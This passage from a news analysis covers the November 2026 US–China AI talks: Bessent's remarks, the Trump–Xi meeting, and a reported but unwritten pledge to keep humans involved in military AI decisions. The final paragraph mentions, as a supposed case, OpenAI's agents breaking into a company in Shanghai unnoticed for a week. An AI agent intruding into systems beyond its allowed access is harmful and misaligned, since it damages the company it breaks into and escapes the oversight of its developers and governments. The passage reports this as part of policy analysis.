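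On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The meeting brought promises of more cooperation but no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

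In a television interview the next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Bessent's two phrases also differ in scope, because a drone that picks its own target makes a military decision, but few commanders would call it a major action. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower commitment to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing.

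United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed another round of talks for November 27. No public account of it seems to have appeared by December 4, so it is unclear whether the round took place. The Cairo Review predicted in the summer that the talks would be more useful for managing crises than for limiting AI, and they have not yet gone beyond crisis management.

Placing the dialogue inside the trade talks gives it access to senior officials, but also exposes it to every dispute over chips and tariffs. The incident channel depends on what each government knows about its own developers, and neither government has published a definition of an incident. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a company in Shanghai in July, Washington couldn't have warned Beijing for a week, because OpenAI hadn't noticed. Even once OpenAI noticed, no general federal law would have required it to tell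 Washington.
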